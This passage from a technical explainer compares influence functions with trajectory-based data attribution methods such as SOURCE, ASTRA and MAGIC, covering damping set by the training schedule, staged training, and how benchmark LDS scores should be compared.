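In a sharply curved direction, the exponential is close to zero and the factor is about $1/\sigma$, as in an undamped influence function. In a flat direction, the factor is about $\eta K$. Later training does little there to cancel the example's pushes on the weights, so they simply add up. Bae and colleagues point out that the damped inverse $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ behaves in nearly the same way if the damping is

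$$\lambda=\frac{1}{\eta K}$$

An influence function is therefore approximately SOURCE with a single segment, and the length of training determines its damping.

### Damping from two published numbers

Suppose a model trained for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.1. Then $\eta K$ is 10 and the damping is 0.1.

| Curvature | Unrolled factor $F(\sigma)$ | Undamped inverse | Damped inverse |
|---|---|---|---|
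| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.18 | 4.64 | 5.56 | 3.57 |
| 0.01 | 9.52 | 100 | 9.09 |

The undamped inverse is too large by a factor of ten in the flattest direction, because it describes a minimum that training did not reach in 100 steps. The damped inverse is close in all three directions.

The middle row is almost the worst case. In *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*, Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2018) compared stopping gradient descent early with ridge regression, which penalises large weights. An inequality from their proof implies that $F(\sigma)$ is always between 1 and 1.2985 times the damped inverse. They also note that no single penalty makes the two methods equal in every direction.

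Even a gap of at most 30% in each direction can change a ranking. If one direction contributes 1.00 to a document's damped score and another contributes −0.90, the total is 0.10. If only the negative contribution grows by 30%, to −1.17, the total becomes −0.17. The two formulas should therefore agree best on documents whose contributions mostly have the same sign.

This damping requires no checkpoints. The developer only has to publish the learning rate and the number of steps, or the schedule if the learning rate varied, since $\eta K$ is the sum of the learning rates over the run. Someone using EK-FAC can avoid the 30% gap by multiplying by $F(\sigma)$ instead of dividing by $\sigma+\lambda$, because EK-FAC provides an explicit eigenvalue for each direction.

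With a momentum of 0.9, repeated gradients in the same direction move the weights about ten times as far, so Bae and colleagues divide the learning rate by $1-0.9$ in the calculation. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used this momentum to train a small network to predict concrete strength for 580 steps, with a learning rate of 0.03 after a short warm-up. The implied damping is about 0.006, but it would be ten times as large if momentum were ignored.

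Bae and colleagues compared SOURCE with influence functions that used a damping of only $10^{-8}$. In a direction with curvature $10^{-6}$, such an influence function multiplies the gradient by about a million, whereas with a damping of 0.006 it would multiply it by about 170. Some of SOURCE's advantage in their tests may therefore come from better damping rather than from the checkpoints. A fairer comparison gives the influence function the damping that SOURCE implies. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the ASTRA solver, makes this comparison.

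Too much damping is also harmful. On handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues found that influence scores predicted retraining worse when computed using only the sharply curved directions. They also showed that stopping an iterative solver such as LiSSA after $J$ iterations with step size $\alpha$ adds a damping of about $1/(\alpha J)$. The algebra is the same as for a training run of $J$ steps. A user who sets the damping to $1/(\eta K)$ but stops the solver early will therefore get more damping than intended.

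Two numbers are not enough for Adam or AdamW, which scale each weight's step separately. Bae and colleagues represent the scaling by a matrix $P$, which they treat as constant within a segment. The shift in the weights is then approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}\big(H+\lambda P^{-1}\big)^{-1}g$$

For Adam, the entries of $P^{-1}$ are roughly the typical sizes of each weight's batch gradients. If that size is 0.01 for one weight and 0.0001 for another, the first gets a hundred times as much damping. The developer can read these sizes from the optimizer state. An outsider could estimate them from batch gradients at the final weights, but the estimate would be poor if the gradients changed a lot during training. The formula also assumes that removing the example leaves $P$ unchanged, whereas AdamW-influence tracks how the removal changes the optimizer's running averages.

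### The final gradient and the average gradient

Even with the right damping, a final-weights influence function uses the example's gradient at the end of training, while SOURCE averages it over the checkpoints in each segment. The difference matters most for text the model has learned well.

Suppose the probability of the correct next word in one document is 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99 at four checkpoints, while in another document it stays at 0.7. The size of the gradient is roughly proportional to one minus this probability, which averages 0.38 and ends at 0.01 for the first document, and is 0.30 throughout for the second. If the gradients are otherwise alike, the first document is slightly more important when judged by the average over checkpoints, but thirty times less important when judged by the final gradient.

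Averaging the gradient over training isn't always better than using the final gradient. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 1, the last 22 steps account for 90% of the sum in the unrolled formula, because later training has nearly cancelled the effects of earlier steps. The final gradient may then be closer to the relevant one than an average over all 100 steps. With a curvature of 0.01, all the steps count almost equally, and the average is better. The final gradient is most misleading in flat directions, where documents keep the influence they had early in training.

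SOURCE also averages the curvature, which a final-weights method measures only once. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and curvature may change drastically while a large transformer is pretraining, so constant averages may approximate them badly. Using more segments reduces the error but takes more computation, because each checkpoint needs its own EK-FAC factors and training gradients. With six checkpoints, SOURCE needs about six times as much computation as an influence function.

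### Adding a second training stage

Suppose the model now trains for another 100 steps at the same learning rate on different data. In each direction, the second stage multiplies the shift left by the first stage by

$$e^{-\eta_2K_2\sigma_2}$$

where the subscripts refer to the second stage. If the curvatures are still 1 and 0.01, the factors are 0.00005 and 0.90. The second stage almost completely removes the first stage's influence in the sharply curved direction but leaves most of it in the flat one.

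A single final-weights formula has no such factor. The usual way to apply it is to combine the two datasets. If each contains $N$ documents, the combined formula uses 200 steps, a damping of 0.05 and a weight of $1/(2N)$ per document. The table compares the results, leaving out a common factor of $1/N$.

| Document and formula | Curvature 1 | Curvature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage document, two segments | 0.00005 | 8.61 |
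| Second-stage document, two segments | 1.00 | 9.52 |
| Document from either stage, combined formula | 0.48 | 8.33 |

The combined formula gives a value close to the average of the correct values for the two stages. In the flat direction, it is also close to each stage's value. In the sharp direction, it gives about half the correct value for a second-stage document and about 10,000 times the correct value for a first-stage one. How much this distorts the scores depends on which directions make up the query's gradient.

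The length of the second stage also matters. Ten steps of light fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01 would leave 90% of the earlier influence even in the sharp direction. Ruis and colleagues left out the fine-tuning stage when they traced a chat model's answers back to pretraining, which amounts to setting the factor to 1. That is reasonable after light fine-tuning but not after a long stage at a high learning rate.

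Someone who knows the second stage's data, learning rate and length could estimate the missing factor by measuring the curvature of that stage's loss at the final weights, but only if the curvature stayed fairly stable during the stage. They would also need the model from the end of the first stage to compute the first-stage documents' gradients, because the second stage changes those gradients.

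### Influence functions as the limit of long training

SOURCE replaces a changing run with averages. Mlodozeniec and colleagues take a different approach and prove what happens to the exact unrolled derivative if training continues indefinitely. Let $r_t$ be the estimated shift in the weights at step $t$ from removing the example. It follows

$$r_{t+1}=(I-\eta_tH_t)\,r_t+\frac{\eta_t\delta_t}{B}\,g_t$$

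where $\delta_t$ counts how often the example appears in the batch at step $t$, and $g_t$ is its gradient at that step. In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, each step cancels $\eta\sigma r$ of the existing shift and, on average, adds $\eta g/N$. The two balance when $r=g/(N\sigma)$, which is the influence function.

The theorem makes this precise for plain stochastic gradient descent. The dataset must stay fixed, every batch must be an independent random draw from it, and every example must be equally likely to appear. If the run converges to a local minimum and the conditions in the table below hold, then with probability 1 the shift approaches the set of vectors

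$$\frac{1}{N}H^{+}g+n,\qquad Hn=0$$

where $H$ and $g$ are the Hessian and the example's gradient at that minimum. The pseudoinverse $H^{+}$ divides by the curvature in curved directions and gives zero in perfectly flat ones. The remaining part, $n$, lies entirely in the flat directions. It depends on the history of the run and may never settle, so an influence function can't capture it.

The loss need not be convex, and it can have many minima. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the belief that influence functions need convexity a common misconception. At any strict local minimum, the formula describes how that minimum moves. If training instead converges to a saddle point, where the loss curves downwards in some direction, they expect the shift to grow without limit.

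| Condition | How well large-model training meets it |
|---|---|
| The loss's Hessian and the example's gradient are bounded and change at a bounded rate | Plausible for the weights a stable run visits, but not for all possible weights |
| The learning rates add up to infinity, but their squares add up to a finite number | No finite run can meet it, and continuing forever at a constant rate would violate the second part |
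| The weights and $r_t$ stay bounded | Plausible for the weights in a stable run, but checking $r_t$ requires unrolling |
| At every local minimum, the example's gradient has no component in a flat direction | True for training examples if the Gauss-Newton matrix replaces the Hessian |
| At the local minima, all nonzero curvatures exceed some fixed positive number | Possible, but convergence is very slow if that number is tiny |
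| Close to the minima, gradient descent with infinitely small steps converges uniformly, and its distance from the minimum, added up over time, is finite | Unknown, and not relevant unless the run gets close to a minimum |

The fourth condition holds for the Gauss-Newton matrix because moving the weights along one of its flat directions leaves the model's predictions on the training data unchanged, to a first approximation, so no training example's gradient has a component along that direction. Mlodozeniec and colleagues consider the last condition the most significant technically, though much weaker than the strong convexity usually assumed for influence functions.

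In a test of the theorem on the concrete data, the correlation between the effects predicted by unrolled differentiation and by influence functions rose to about 90% late in training, and it was higher at lower learning rates. The query's gradient had only a tiny component in the flat directions, so the missing part $n$ barely affected the predictions. The result supports the theorem for a small network trained with repeated passes over the data. But the test compares the two estimates only with each other, so it doesn't show whether either one predicts the effect of retraining.

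The two formulas need not agree more closely as training continues, so a somewhat longer run doesn't guarantee a more accurate influence function. *The Curse of Unrolling* (2022) proves that, on quadratic losses, a method that eventually converges fast first goes through a phase in which the error in the unrolled derivative grows. *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling* (2026) studies the same initial increase in more general iterative algorithms. It can happen in data attribution because the training example's gradient changes as the weights approach the minimum. For a quadratic loss with curvature $h$ and learning rate $\eta$, this change adds an error after $K$ steps that is roughly proportional to $K(1-\eta h)^K$. If $\eta h$ is 0.01, that expression equals 9 after 10 steps, 37 after 100 and 0.04 after 1,000. SOURCE's derivation leaves out this effect within a segment because it holds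 the gradient constant there.

### Applying the theorem to language models

Real runs end, so the requirement that the learning rates add up to infinity always fails. How much this matters depends on the curvature. If we treat the run as one segment, $F(\sigma)$ reaches 95% of its limit when $\eta K\sigma$ is 3. A direction with curvature 1 reaches that level when the learning rates add up to 3, but a direction with curvature $10^{-6}$ needs a total of 3 million. Wang and colleagues assumed a schedule for data value embedding that caps this total at $2C$, so the implied damping never falls below $1/(2C)$. Under that schedule, the undamped formula in the theorem would be wrong in flat directions even after a very long run. Damping based on the published schedule corrects most of this error.

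Training on each document only once causes a different problem. The theorem relies on the example returning repeatedly, so that new pushes replace the ones that later training cancels, but a document that appears once gives a single push, which then fades. With one pass, the expected number of appearances in SOURCE's formula is 1 over the whole run, so the score is an average over all the positions the document could have had. In the 100-step example, an average of 10% of the push remains in the sharp direction. A document in the last batch keeps all of its push, ten times the average, and one seen fifty steps earlier keeps almost none. In the flat direction, between 91% and 100% of the push remains at every position, so the average is accurate for every document.

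A final-weights influence function may therefore work reasonably well after a single pass for queries that depend mainly on flat directions. When sharp directions matter, knowing the batch order would help even without checkpoints, because the number of steps after a document can be used to estimate how much of its effect on the weights remains. A single pass may also end while the loss is still falling, before the run reaches the minimum that the theorem requires.

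The theorem doesn't cover Adam either, but SOURCE's formula suggests that the optimizer matters less as training goes on. The scaling matrix $P$ appears only in the damping term $\lambda P^{-1}$, and $\lambda$ shrinks as the learning rates add up, so in sharply curved directions the result approaches $H^{-1}g$ whatever the scaling. Deng and colleagues got large gains from matching the optimizer in short runs, where the damping term is still large, so their results may overstate how much the optimizer matters in long runs. However, this argument treats $P$ as constant and unaffected by the removal, and flat directions remain sensitive to the optimizer for much longer.

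A change in the data mix is the most serious violation, because longer training makes it worse. Once a document leaves the mix, the recursion for $r_t$ adds nothing new for it, and each step cancels more of the existing shift. If the last stage continued forever under the theorem's other conditions, the document's influence would fall to zero in every curved direction, but an influence function computed on the combined data would still give it a nonzero score there. If the document stays in the mix but appears less often, its influence approaches a value that depends on its share of the final mix. For a model with a long last stage, the curvature sample and the weight of each document should therefore follow that stage's data mix, not the average over the whole run.

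## Testing both estimates against retrained models

If the theory is right, an influence function should predict the results of retraining about as well as a trajectory method when the model was trained close to a minimum on one fixed dataset. Checkpoints should help more when training stopped early or switched to different data. Bae and colleagues tested both predictions with SOURCE.

### Retraining on half the data

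For each task, Bae and colleagues drew 100 random halves of the training data, retrained the model on each half with 5 to 100 seeds, and computed the LDS. The tasks included predicting concrete strength, classifying images and sentences, and fine-tuning GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. SOURCE and TracIn used six checkpoints from the run, and SOURCE divided them equally into early, middle and late segments. The EK-FAC influence function and TRAK, a related method that compresses the gradients with random projections, used only the final weights.

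The most detailed results are for FashionMNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The model was a small network trained for 20 epochs on about a tenth of the collection. The table gives each method's LDS from one training run and from scores averaged over ten runs with different seeds. The 95% confidence intervals extend at most 0.03 either way.

| Method | What it needs from each run | One run | Ten runs |
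|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | Final weights | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| EK-FAC influence function | Final weights | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| HYDRA | Weights at every step | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| TracIn | Six checkpoints | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| SOURCE, averaging the weights in each segment | Six checkpoints | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | Six checkpoints | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Information from the training run didn't help much by itself. TracIn and HYDRA both used it but ignored curvature, and both did worse than the influence function. HYDRA had closely matched the full unrolled calculation in its own test on 500 clothing images, but it predicted retraining poorly here. SOURCE uses both checkpoints and curvature, and it did best. A version of SOURCE that averages the weights kept most of the advantage while using about three times as much computation as an influence function, compared with six times for full SOURCE.

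The influence function used a damping of only $10^{-8}$, which may account for some of SOURCE's lead here. A damping matched to the length of the run, about 1,920 steps at a learning rate of 0.03 and a momentum of 0.9, would be about 0.0017. So the difference between the influence function's 0.30 and SOURCE's 0.46 is an upper estimate of what the checkpoints added on this task, unless more damping would have made the influence function worse.

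With a single run, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task with a fixed dataset and near-complete training. Several segments typically worked better than one, although one could also work well. With ten runs, SOURCE still had the highest LDS on every task except CIFAR-10, which used a convolutional network called ResNet-9. All the methods did much worse when Bae and colleagues removed only one example, because the noise from retraining hid its effect.

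### Averaging over several runs

On the clothing pictures, scores averaged over ten sets of final weights predicted the results of retraining almost as well as scores from the checkpoints of one run (an LDS of 0.45 against 0.46). This averaging, called ensembling, helps because each run ends at different weights, so its scores contain errors that another run wouldn't repeat. The LDS compares the scores with an average over seeds, and ensembling brings them closer to that average.

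Ensembling can't remove errors that every run shares. TracIn rose only from 0.20 to 0.21, so its errors must be mostly of this kind. A simple model of the gain treats each score as a part that is common to all runs plus independent noise. With $n$ runs, the correlation with retraining is then

$$r_n=\frac{r_\infty}{\sqrt{1+v/n}}$$

where $v$ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the common part, and $r_\infty$ is the correlation with unlimited runs. Fitting this to the table gives a limit of about 0.48 for the influence function and 0.54 for SOURCE. The gap between them falls from 0.16 with one run to 0.08 with ten, and would settle at about 0.06. This is a rough calculation from two points per method, but it suggests that ensembling can replace over half of what SOURCE added on this task.

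Ensembling is little help to someone studying a large released model, because ten sets of final weights require ten training runs. A developer able to do ten runs could much more easily save six checkpoints from one. Ensembling is practical for short fine-tuning runs, which a user can repeat with new seeds. Even then, it estimates the average effect of removal across runs, so it doesn't suit questions about one particular model.

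### Stopping early and changing the data

Bae and colleagues then designed tests that break the assumptions behind influence functions. In the first two, they replaced 30% of the target values in the concrete data with random numbers and gave 30% of the clothing pictures random labels. They trained for only three epochs, so that the networks wouldn't fit the errors, and saved a checkpoint after each one. SOURCE did best, and influence functions did worse than TracIn on both tasks, although they had done better after longer training.

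This reversal is good evidence that an influence function with almost no damping fails after short training, but weaker evidence that checkpoints are necessary. The clothing run had 288 steps, and its schedule implies a damping of about 0.035, which is millions of times larger than the $10^{-8}$ that the influence function used.

Their experiment with linear models clarifies the role of early stopping. They trained a linear regression on the concrete data and a logistic regression on medical records of diabetes, again for three epochs. Unlike neural networks, these models don't have many separate minima, so retraining can't lead to a different one. SOURCE still predicted retraining better than the influence function, whatever share of the data they removed. Its advantage was largest after a few epochs and shrank as training continued. At the exact minimum, which they computed directly, the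 influence function predicted retraining well, even when they removed only one example.

SOURCE used only one segment in these linear tests, so it was close to an influence function with damping set by the training schedule. In a linear regression, the curvature is also the same at every checkpoint, so the checkpoints contribute only the average of each example's gradient. Publishing the learning rate and the number of steps could probably close much of the gap in that case.

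Estimates from the final weights are harder to correct when a model is trained in stages. In one test, Bae and colleagues trained a small network for 20 epochs on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees, then for 10 epochs on digits rotated by 30 degrees. In the other, they fine-tuned ResNet-50 for 30 epochs on cartoons, photographs and sketches, then for 10 epochs on paintings. The methods had to predict how removing data from the first stage would affect the model's results on queries from the second.

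Bae and colleagues computed the influence function on both datasets combined, but applied SOURCE with each stage as a segment. SOURCE performed strongly on both tasks. In the tests with early stopping and staged training, SOURCE with a single run usually beat ten-run ensembles of the other methods.

These results support the theoretical objection to combining the stages, but they don't show which of the training records SOURCE needed. SOURCE used the weights from the first stage, the boundary between the stages, and both learning rates. Bae and colleagues didn't test an influence function that used the boundary and learning rates without the earlier weights. Such a test would show whether developers need to release the weights from before the last stage or only a description of that stage.

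### Removing the highest-ranked examples

A user who wants to find the source of an answer cares mainly about the highest-ranked training examples. To test these, Bae and colleagues selected 100 test examples that the model classified correctly under five different seeds. For each one, they removed the training examples that a method ranked as most helpful, retrained the model with three seeds, and checked whether it now misclassified the test example. With a better method, removing fewer training examples should be enough to cause a misclassification.

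SOURCE identified such examples better than the other methods on clothing pictures, CIFAR-10, pairs of sentences, and rotated digits, though it had not done best on CIFAR-10 when measured by the LDS. Its advantage was larger on the rotated digits, where training had two stages.

The two results are compatible because the tests use the scores differently. The LDS adds up the scores of every example in a subset, so one badly exaggerated score can spoil it, as Wang, Nguyen and colleagues point out. The removal test depends only on which examples rank highest. A method can therefore find the right documents but misjudge their total effect, or predict the effect of random subsets well but rank a few wrong documents at the top.

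### Improving the EK-FAC calculation

SOURCE and the influence function both used EK-FAC to estimate curvature in these tests, so an error in EK-FAC could make both less accurate. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues developed ASTRA, a solver that reduces this error with more computation.

An influence function has to multiply the query's gradient $q$ by the inverse of the damped curvature $G+\lambda I$. If a candidate answer $u$ is correct, then multiplying it by $G+\lambda I$ gives back $q$. ASTRA measures how far the result is from $q$ on a random batch of training data, then uses EK-FAC to turn the difference into a correction:

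$$u_{k+1}=u_k-\alpha(P+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(G_k+\lambda I)u_k-q\big]$$

Here $P$ is the EK-FAC approximation, $G_k$ is the Gauss-Newton matrix estimated from the batch, and $\alpha$ is the size of the correction.

Suppose the damped curvature in one direction is 4, but EK-FAC estimates it as 5, and the query's gradient in that direction is 1. EK-FAC gives 1/5 = 0.20, while the correct answer is 1/4 = 0.25. Multiplying 0.20 by the true curvature gives 0.80, which is 0.20 less than the gradient. Dividing that shortfall by 5 gives a correction of 0.04, so the next answer is 0.24, and the one after that is 0.248. The answers approach 0.25 even though each correction uses EK-FAC's wrong estimate, because the corrections reach zero only when the answer times the true curvature equals the gradient.

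In practice, the corrections are smaller because each batch gives only a noisy estimate of the curvature. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues ran 200 iterations on most tasks and 300 on GPT-2, far fewer than LiSSA often needs. ASTRA repeats these iterations for every query, but when a user searches a whole corpus, they take little compute compared with calculating a gradient for every document.

ASTRA improved the LDS of influence functions on almost every task. With it, a single model often reached about 0.5 and an ensemble about 0.6. The largest gain came from ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, where the ensemble's score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA. Convolutional layers apply the same weights at every position in an image. To handle them, EK-FAC assumes that the gradients at different positions are uncorrelated and have the same statistics, which ASTRA doesn't need to assume.

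This result shows that a poor solver can make an influence function look unreliable even when the final weights contain enough information for a much better score. It may also help explain why SOURCE, which applied EK-FAC to the same kind of network, lost its lead on CIFAR-10. The gain is probably smaller for language models because standard transformers have no convolutional layers.

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues also applied ASTRA to SOURCE, and based the influence function's damping on SOURCE's segments. They were comparing solvers, so they didn't calculate how much of SOURCE's lead over influence functions came from solver error. That share can't be worked out from the jump from 0.25 to 0.6, because better curvature improved SOURCE too in most settings. On the clothing pictures, the better solver helped much more after ensembling, and they suggest that randomness in training was the main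 limit for a single model. Solver error therefore probably explains little of the gap between 0.30 and 0.46 on that task.

Two details complicate a direct comparison between the improved methods. The damping for the clothing run was 0.0052, which is right for one of its three segments but three times the value implied by the whole run. Besides using a different solver from the original, the improved SOURCE averages the weights within each segment and replaces part of the unrolled formula with a damped inverse. A fair test of what checkpoints add would use the same solver for both methods and tune the damping separately for each.

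### Differentiating one complete run

MAGIC, a trajectory method by Ilyas and Engstrom, computes the exact derivative of the final loss with respect to every training example's weight. It accounts for the real optimizer, including Adam's running averages, without the simplifications that SOURCE needs.

Like SGD-influence, MAGIC works backwards through the run from the query's gradient at the final weights. Saving every state would take too much space, so the algorithm saves a few and reruns training to recover the others. For $T$ training steps, computation grows roughly as $T\log T$ and the number of stored states roughly as $\log T$. The rerun has to reproduce the original exactly, so it needs the same data order, initial weights and other random choices.

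MAGIC predicts the effect of removing a set of examples by adding up their derivatives. The derivatives are exact, but the prediction is a straight-line approximation, which works best when the change to the training data is small. In the earlier example of a model that trains on three copies of the number 4, the predicted increase in loss from removing one copy is 0.25, and the true increase is 0.375. For removing all three copies, the prediction is 0.75, but the true increase is 7.875.

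The method also requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the data. Many standard training procedures don't, so Ilyas and Engstrom used modified ones. For language models, they added a small positive number inside the square root in Adam's update, which keeps the derivative from growing without bound. Another option is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the method can't attribute anything to the data from those steps.

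The MAGIC paper reports tests in three settings: ResNet-9 trained on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,608 blocks of Wikipedia text, and Gemma-2B fine-tuned on about 300,000 instructions with answers. The Gemma fine-tuning trained only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. Each test removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and compared the measured losses with predictions from MAGIC, TRAK and an EK-FAC influence function.

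| Model, with 1% of the data removed | Final-weights methods | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Gemma-2B on instructions | No better than chance | 0.97 |

MAGIC's predictions were also close to the measured losses in absolute terms, while those of the other methods had the wrong order of magnitude. MAGIC's scores fell as the share of removed data rose to 20%, as the straight-line approximation would suggest.

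These scores are much higher than the 0.73 that AdamW-influence reached on GPT-2, but that test measured the effect of skipping one example at one step. MAGIC's tests also used a smoother training procedure, which makes the straight-line approximation more accurate. Predictions might be less accurate for a model trained with an ordinary procedure.

### Why a fixed seed changes the target

When retraining uses new seeds, the expected error of a prediction $\hat f$ has two parts:

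$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat f-f)^2\big]=\big(\hat f-\mathbb{E}[f]\big)^2+\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

Here $f$ is the measured loss after retraining on a given subset, and the average is over seeds. The best possible prediction is the average loss, which makes the first part zero. The second part is the variation between seeds, which no attribution method can predict from the data. Fixing the seed makes this variation zero, so a perfect score becomes possible.

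Averaging an influence function over many models also changes what it estimates. Suppose that removing a document raises the query's loss by 0.02 on average over many seeds but by 0.05 in the run that produced the released model. The averaged influence function might correctly estimate 0.02 and still be wrong in Ilyas and Engstrom's test, where the right answer is 0.05.

The final-weights methods therefore score low in this test partly because of their errors and partly because of the change of target. With the seed variance that Vary and colleagues measured on CIFAR-10, even a perfect estimate of the average effect would have a correlation of at most about 0.48 with results from one seed, if all of the seed variation differed between subsets. The actual ceiling could be higher, because fixing the seed removes any variation shared by all subsets, or lower, because removing only 1% of the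 data produces smaller effects. The score of 0.25 should be compared with this uncertain ceiling as well as with MAGIC's 0.96.

Ilyas and Engstrom note that averaging accurate single-run predictions over many seeds gives an accurate estimate of the average effect, but what happened in a particular run can't be determined from the average effect. For questions about one released model, a final-weights method may therefore lack information that even a better solver can't supply.

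### The cost of exact attribution

MAGIC differentiates through training again for every query, which takes three to five times as much compute as the original training. One query on CIFAR-10 took about 15 minutes on one A100 processor, and the final-weights methods took 20 to 100 times as long. Their running time hardly rises with more queries, so they become faster overall than MAGIC at about 20 to 100 queries. For a model as expensive to train as Olmo 3, a single query with MAGIC would cost roughly 8 to 14 million dollars.

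*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) presents methods meant to spread this computation over many queries. Differentiation is linear, so a single backward pass through training can compute the scores for a weighted sum of queries. The methods choose a limited number of these sums and use them to estimate each query's scores. A forward pass through the derivatives provides the information needed to separate the queries.

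The reduction in computation depends on how similar the queries' scores are. If the chosen sums capture 90% of the squared length of a query's list of scores, the analysis by Chen, Golubovic and colleagues implies that the LDS falls to about $\sqrt{0.9}$, or 95%, of what MAGIC would achieve. Queries influenced by entirely different documents would need more passes. They tested the approach on ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million weights, where it beat other methods that used the same amount of computation. Ilyas is also an author of this paper, so it isn't independent evidence for MAGIC.

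### An independent comparison on GPT-2

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) provide that independent evidence in *Bergson*. They reimplemented MAGIC, SOURCE and an EK-FAC influence function and compared them on the same task. They also included TrackStar, a final-weights influence function that compresses gradients to save space. Following Ilyas and Engstrom, they fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, then measured the loss of 400 retrained models on 50 queries.

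| Method | Information from the training run | LDS | Ordinary linear correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrackStar | Final weights | 0.184 | 0.206 |
| EK-FAC influence function | Final weights | 0.257 | 0.295 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| MAGIC | The complete run | 0.983 | 0.979 |

The confidence intervals for SOURCE and the EK-FAC influence function don't overlap, so SOURCE's few checkpoints clearly helped. But SOURCE closed less than a fifth of the gap between the influence function and MAGIC, which used the complete training run and made almost perfect predictions.

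MAGIC could score this high only if the retrained models shared the original seed or if changing the seed barely affected fine-tuning. If they shared the seed, the test favours MAGIC, because SOURCE estimates an average over batch orders. The result is still the strongest evidence here for someone who wants to explain a particular fine-tuned model, but it is less useful to a developer deciding whether to drop a data source when training the next model.

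Quirke and colleagues also used MAGIC on a model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuning LoRA adapters on 130 million tokens. They ranked individual tokens by how much each helped the model answer biosecurity questions. Retraining without the top 10% raised the loss on those questions by 0.062, compared with 0.003 when they removed a random 10%. The ranking therefore identified tokens that mattered, in a model much larger than GPT-2. They didn't run the same test with an influence function, so the experiment doesn't show how much the training record added.

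### Which scores can be compared

All of these studies use the LDS, but its value depends on the test. The table shows how much test conditions differed in three of them.

| Study and task | Data removed | Seeds per subset | Score with final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bae and colleagues, clothing pictures | 50% | 10 | 0.30 from one run, 0.45 from ten |
| Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 50 | 0.25 with EK-FAC, 0.6 with ASTRA, both ensembled |
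| Ilyas and Engstrom, CIFAR-10 | 1% | One, the same throughout | 0.25 |

The two scores of 0.25 for CIFAR-10 measure different things. Wang, Nguyen and colleagues trained on 3,072 images and measured how well an ensemble predicted the average effect of removing half of them. Ilyas and Engstrom trained on 50,000 images and measured the effect of removing 1% in one particular run. Because the tests differ, the difference between ASTRA's 0.6 and MAGIC's 0.96 does not measure the value of the training record.

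Tests on the same model and text can also differ in how the model is trained and which layers are scored. Bae and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for three epochs at a learning rate of $3\times10^{-5}$, while Ilyas and Engstrom trained for four epochs at a peak rate of $8\times10^{-4}$, about 27 times as high. Bae and colleagues included the attention layers in their influence scores, but Wang, Nguyen and colleagues used only the MLP layers for GPT-2. It is safest to compare methods within the same row of one experiment's results, such as SOURCE and the influence function on clothing pictures.

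A low score might still come from the test rather than the method. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports retraining experiments with five seeds, in which EK-FAC and two other attribution methods gave results consistent with one another within each seed. It concludes that either the LDS is unreliable or influence functions in general don't capture the true effect of removing individual examples. MAGIC's score of 0.983 on GPT-2 makes it less likely that the LDS is unreliable for that task, because a method could hardly predict the results of 400 retrained models so well if the measurements were mostly noise.

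## Checking the estimates on language models

The tests that compared both families with retraining used either small networks or fine-tuning runs. Language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, where few researchers can afford hundreds of repeat runs. Most studies of attribution in pretraining therefore use easier checks: whether the top-ranked documents contain relevant material, whether different methods agree, when in training a document matters, or whether changing the top-ranked documents changes the model. Doing well on one of these checks doesn't guarantee doing well on another. A document can be relevant even though removing it would have no effect, and two methods can agree because they share an error.

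### Finding the sentences that taught a model

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues chose a grammatical feature or a fact, then trained one model on the full text and another on the text without the sentences that contained it. If only the full-text model got a question right, the removed sentences had probably taught it the answer, at least as a group. The researchers then checked whether attribution methods ranked those sentences highest.

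The models had the GPT-2 architecture and trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens of openly licensed English text. The grammatical tests used pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. The table shows accuracy with the full text and then with the filtered text.

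| Feature and a correct example | 68 million tokens | 130 million | 1.3 billion | 5.6 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 91.7% → 68.5% | 97.1% → 87.5% | 98.1% → 93.4% | 98.1% → 91.3% |
| Reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself") | 58.1% → 61.7% | 59.6% → 56.9% | 74.7% → 30.5% | 75.0% → 49.9% |
| Question word order ("Which girls ran?") | 21.8% → 12.6% | 22.0% → 19.5% | 39.3% → 27.8% | 58.7% → 44.5% |
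| Words that need a negative ("I'm not playing anymore") | 34.0% → 18.0% | 41.0% → 26.0% | 73.0% → 46.0% | 86.0% → 54.0% |

Filtering usually lowered accuracy, which confirms that the removed sentences mattered. But the quantifier scores stayed above 90% in the larger filtered models, and Sindlinger and colleagues suspect that their filter missed some sentences.

Facts were harder to isolate. For each fact, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, a model had to choose the right answer from a list of candidates under three different phrasings. Filtering lowered accuracy only from 18.8% to 15.1% on facts that the general text mentioned often enough to learn. In a separate model trained on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, accuracy fell from 20.5% to 17.3%. Only 52 facts in the general text and 261 in Wikipedia met the condition that the full model answered correctly and the filtered model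 didn't.

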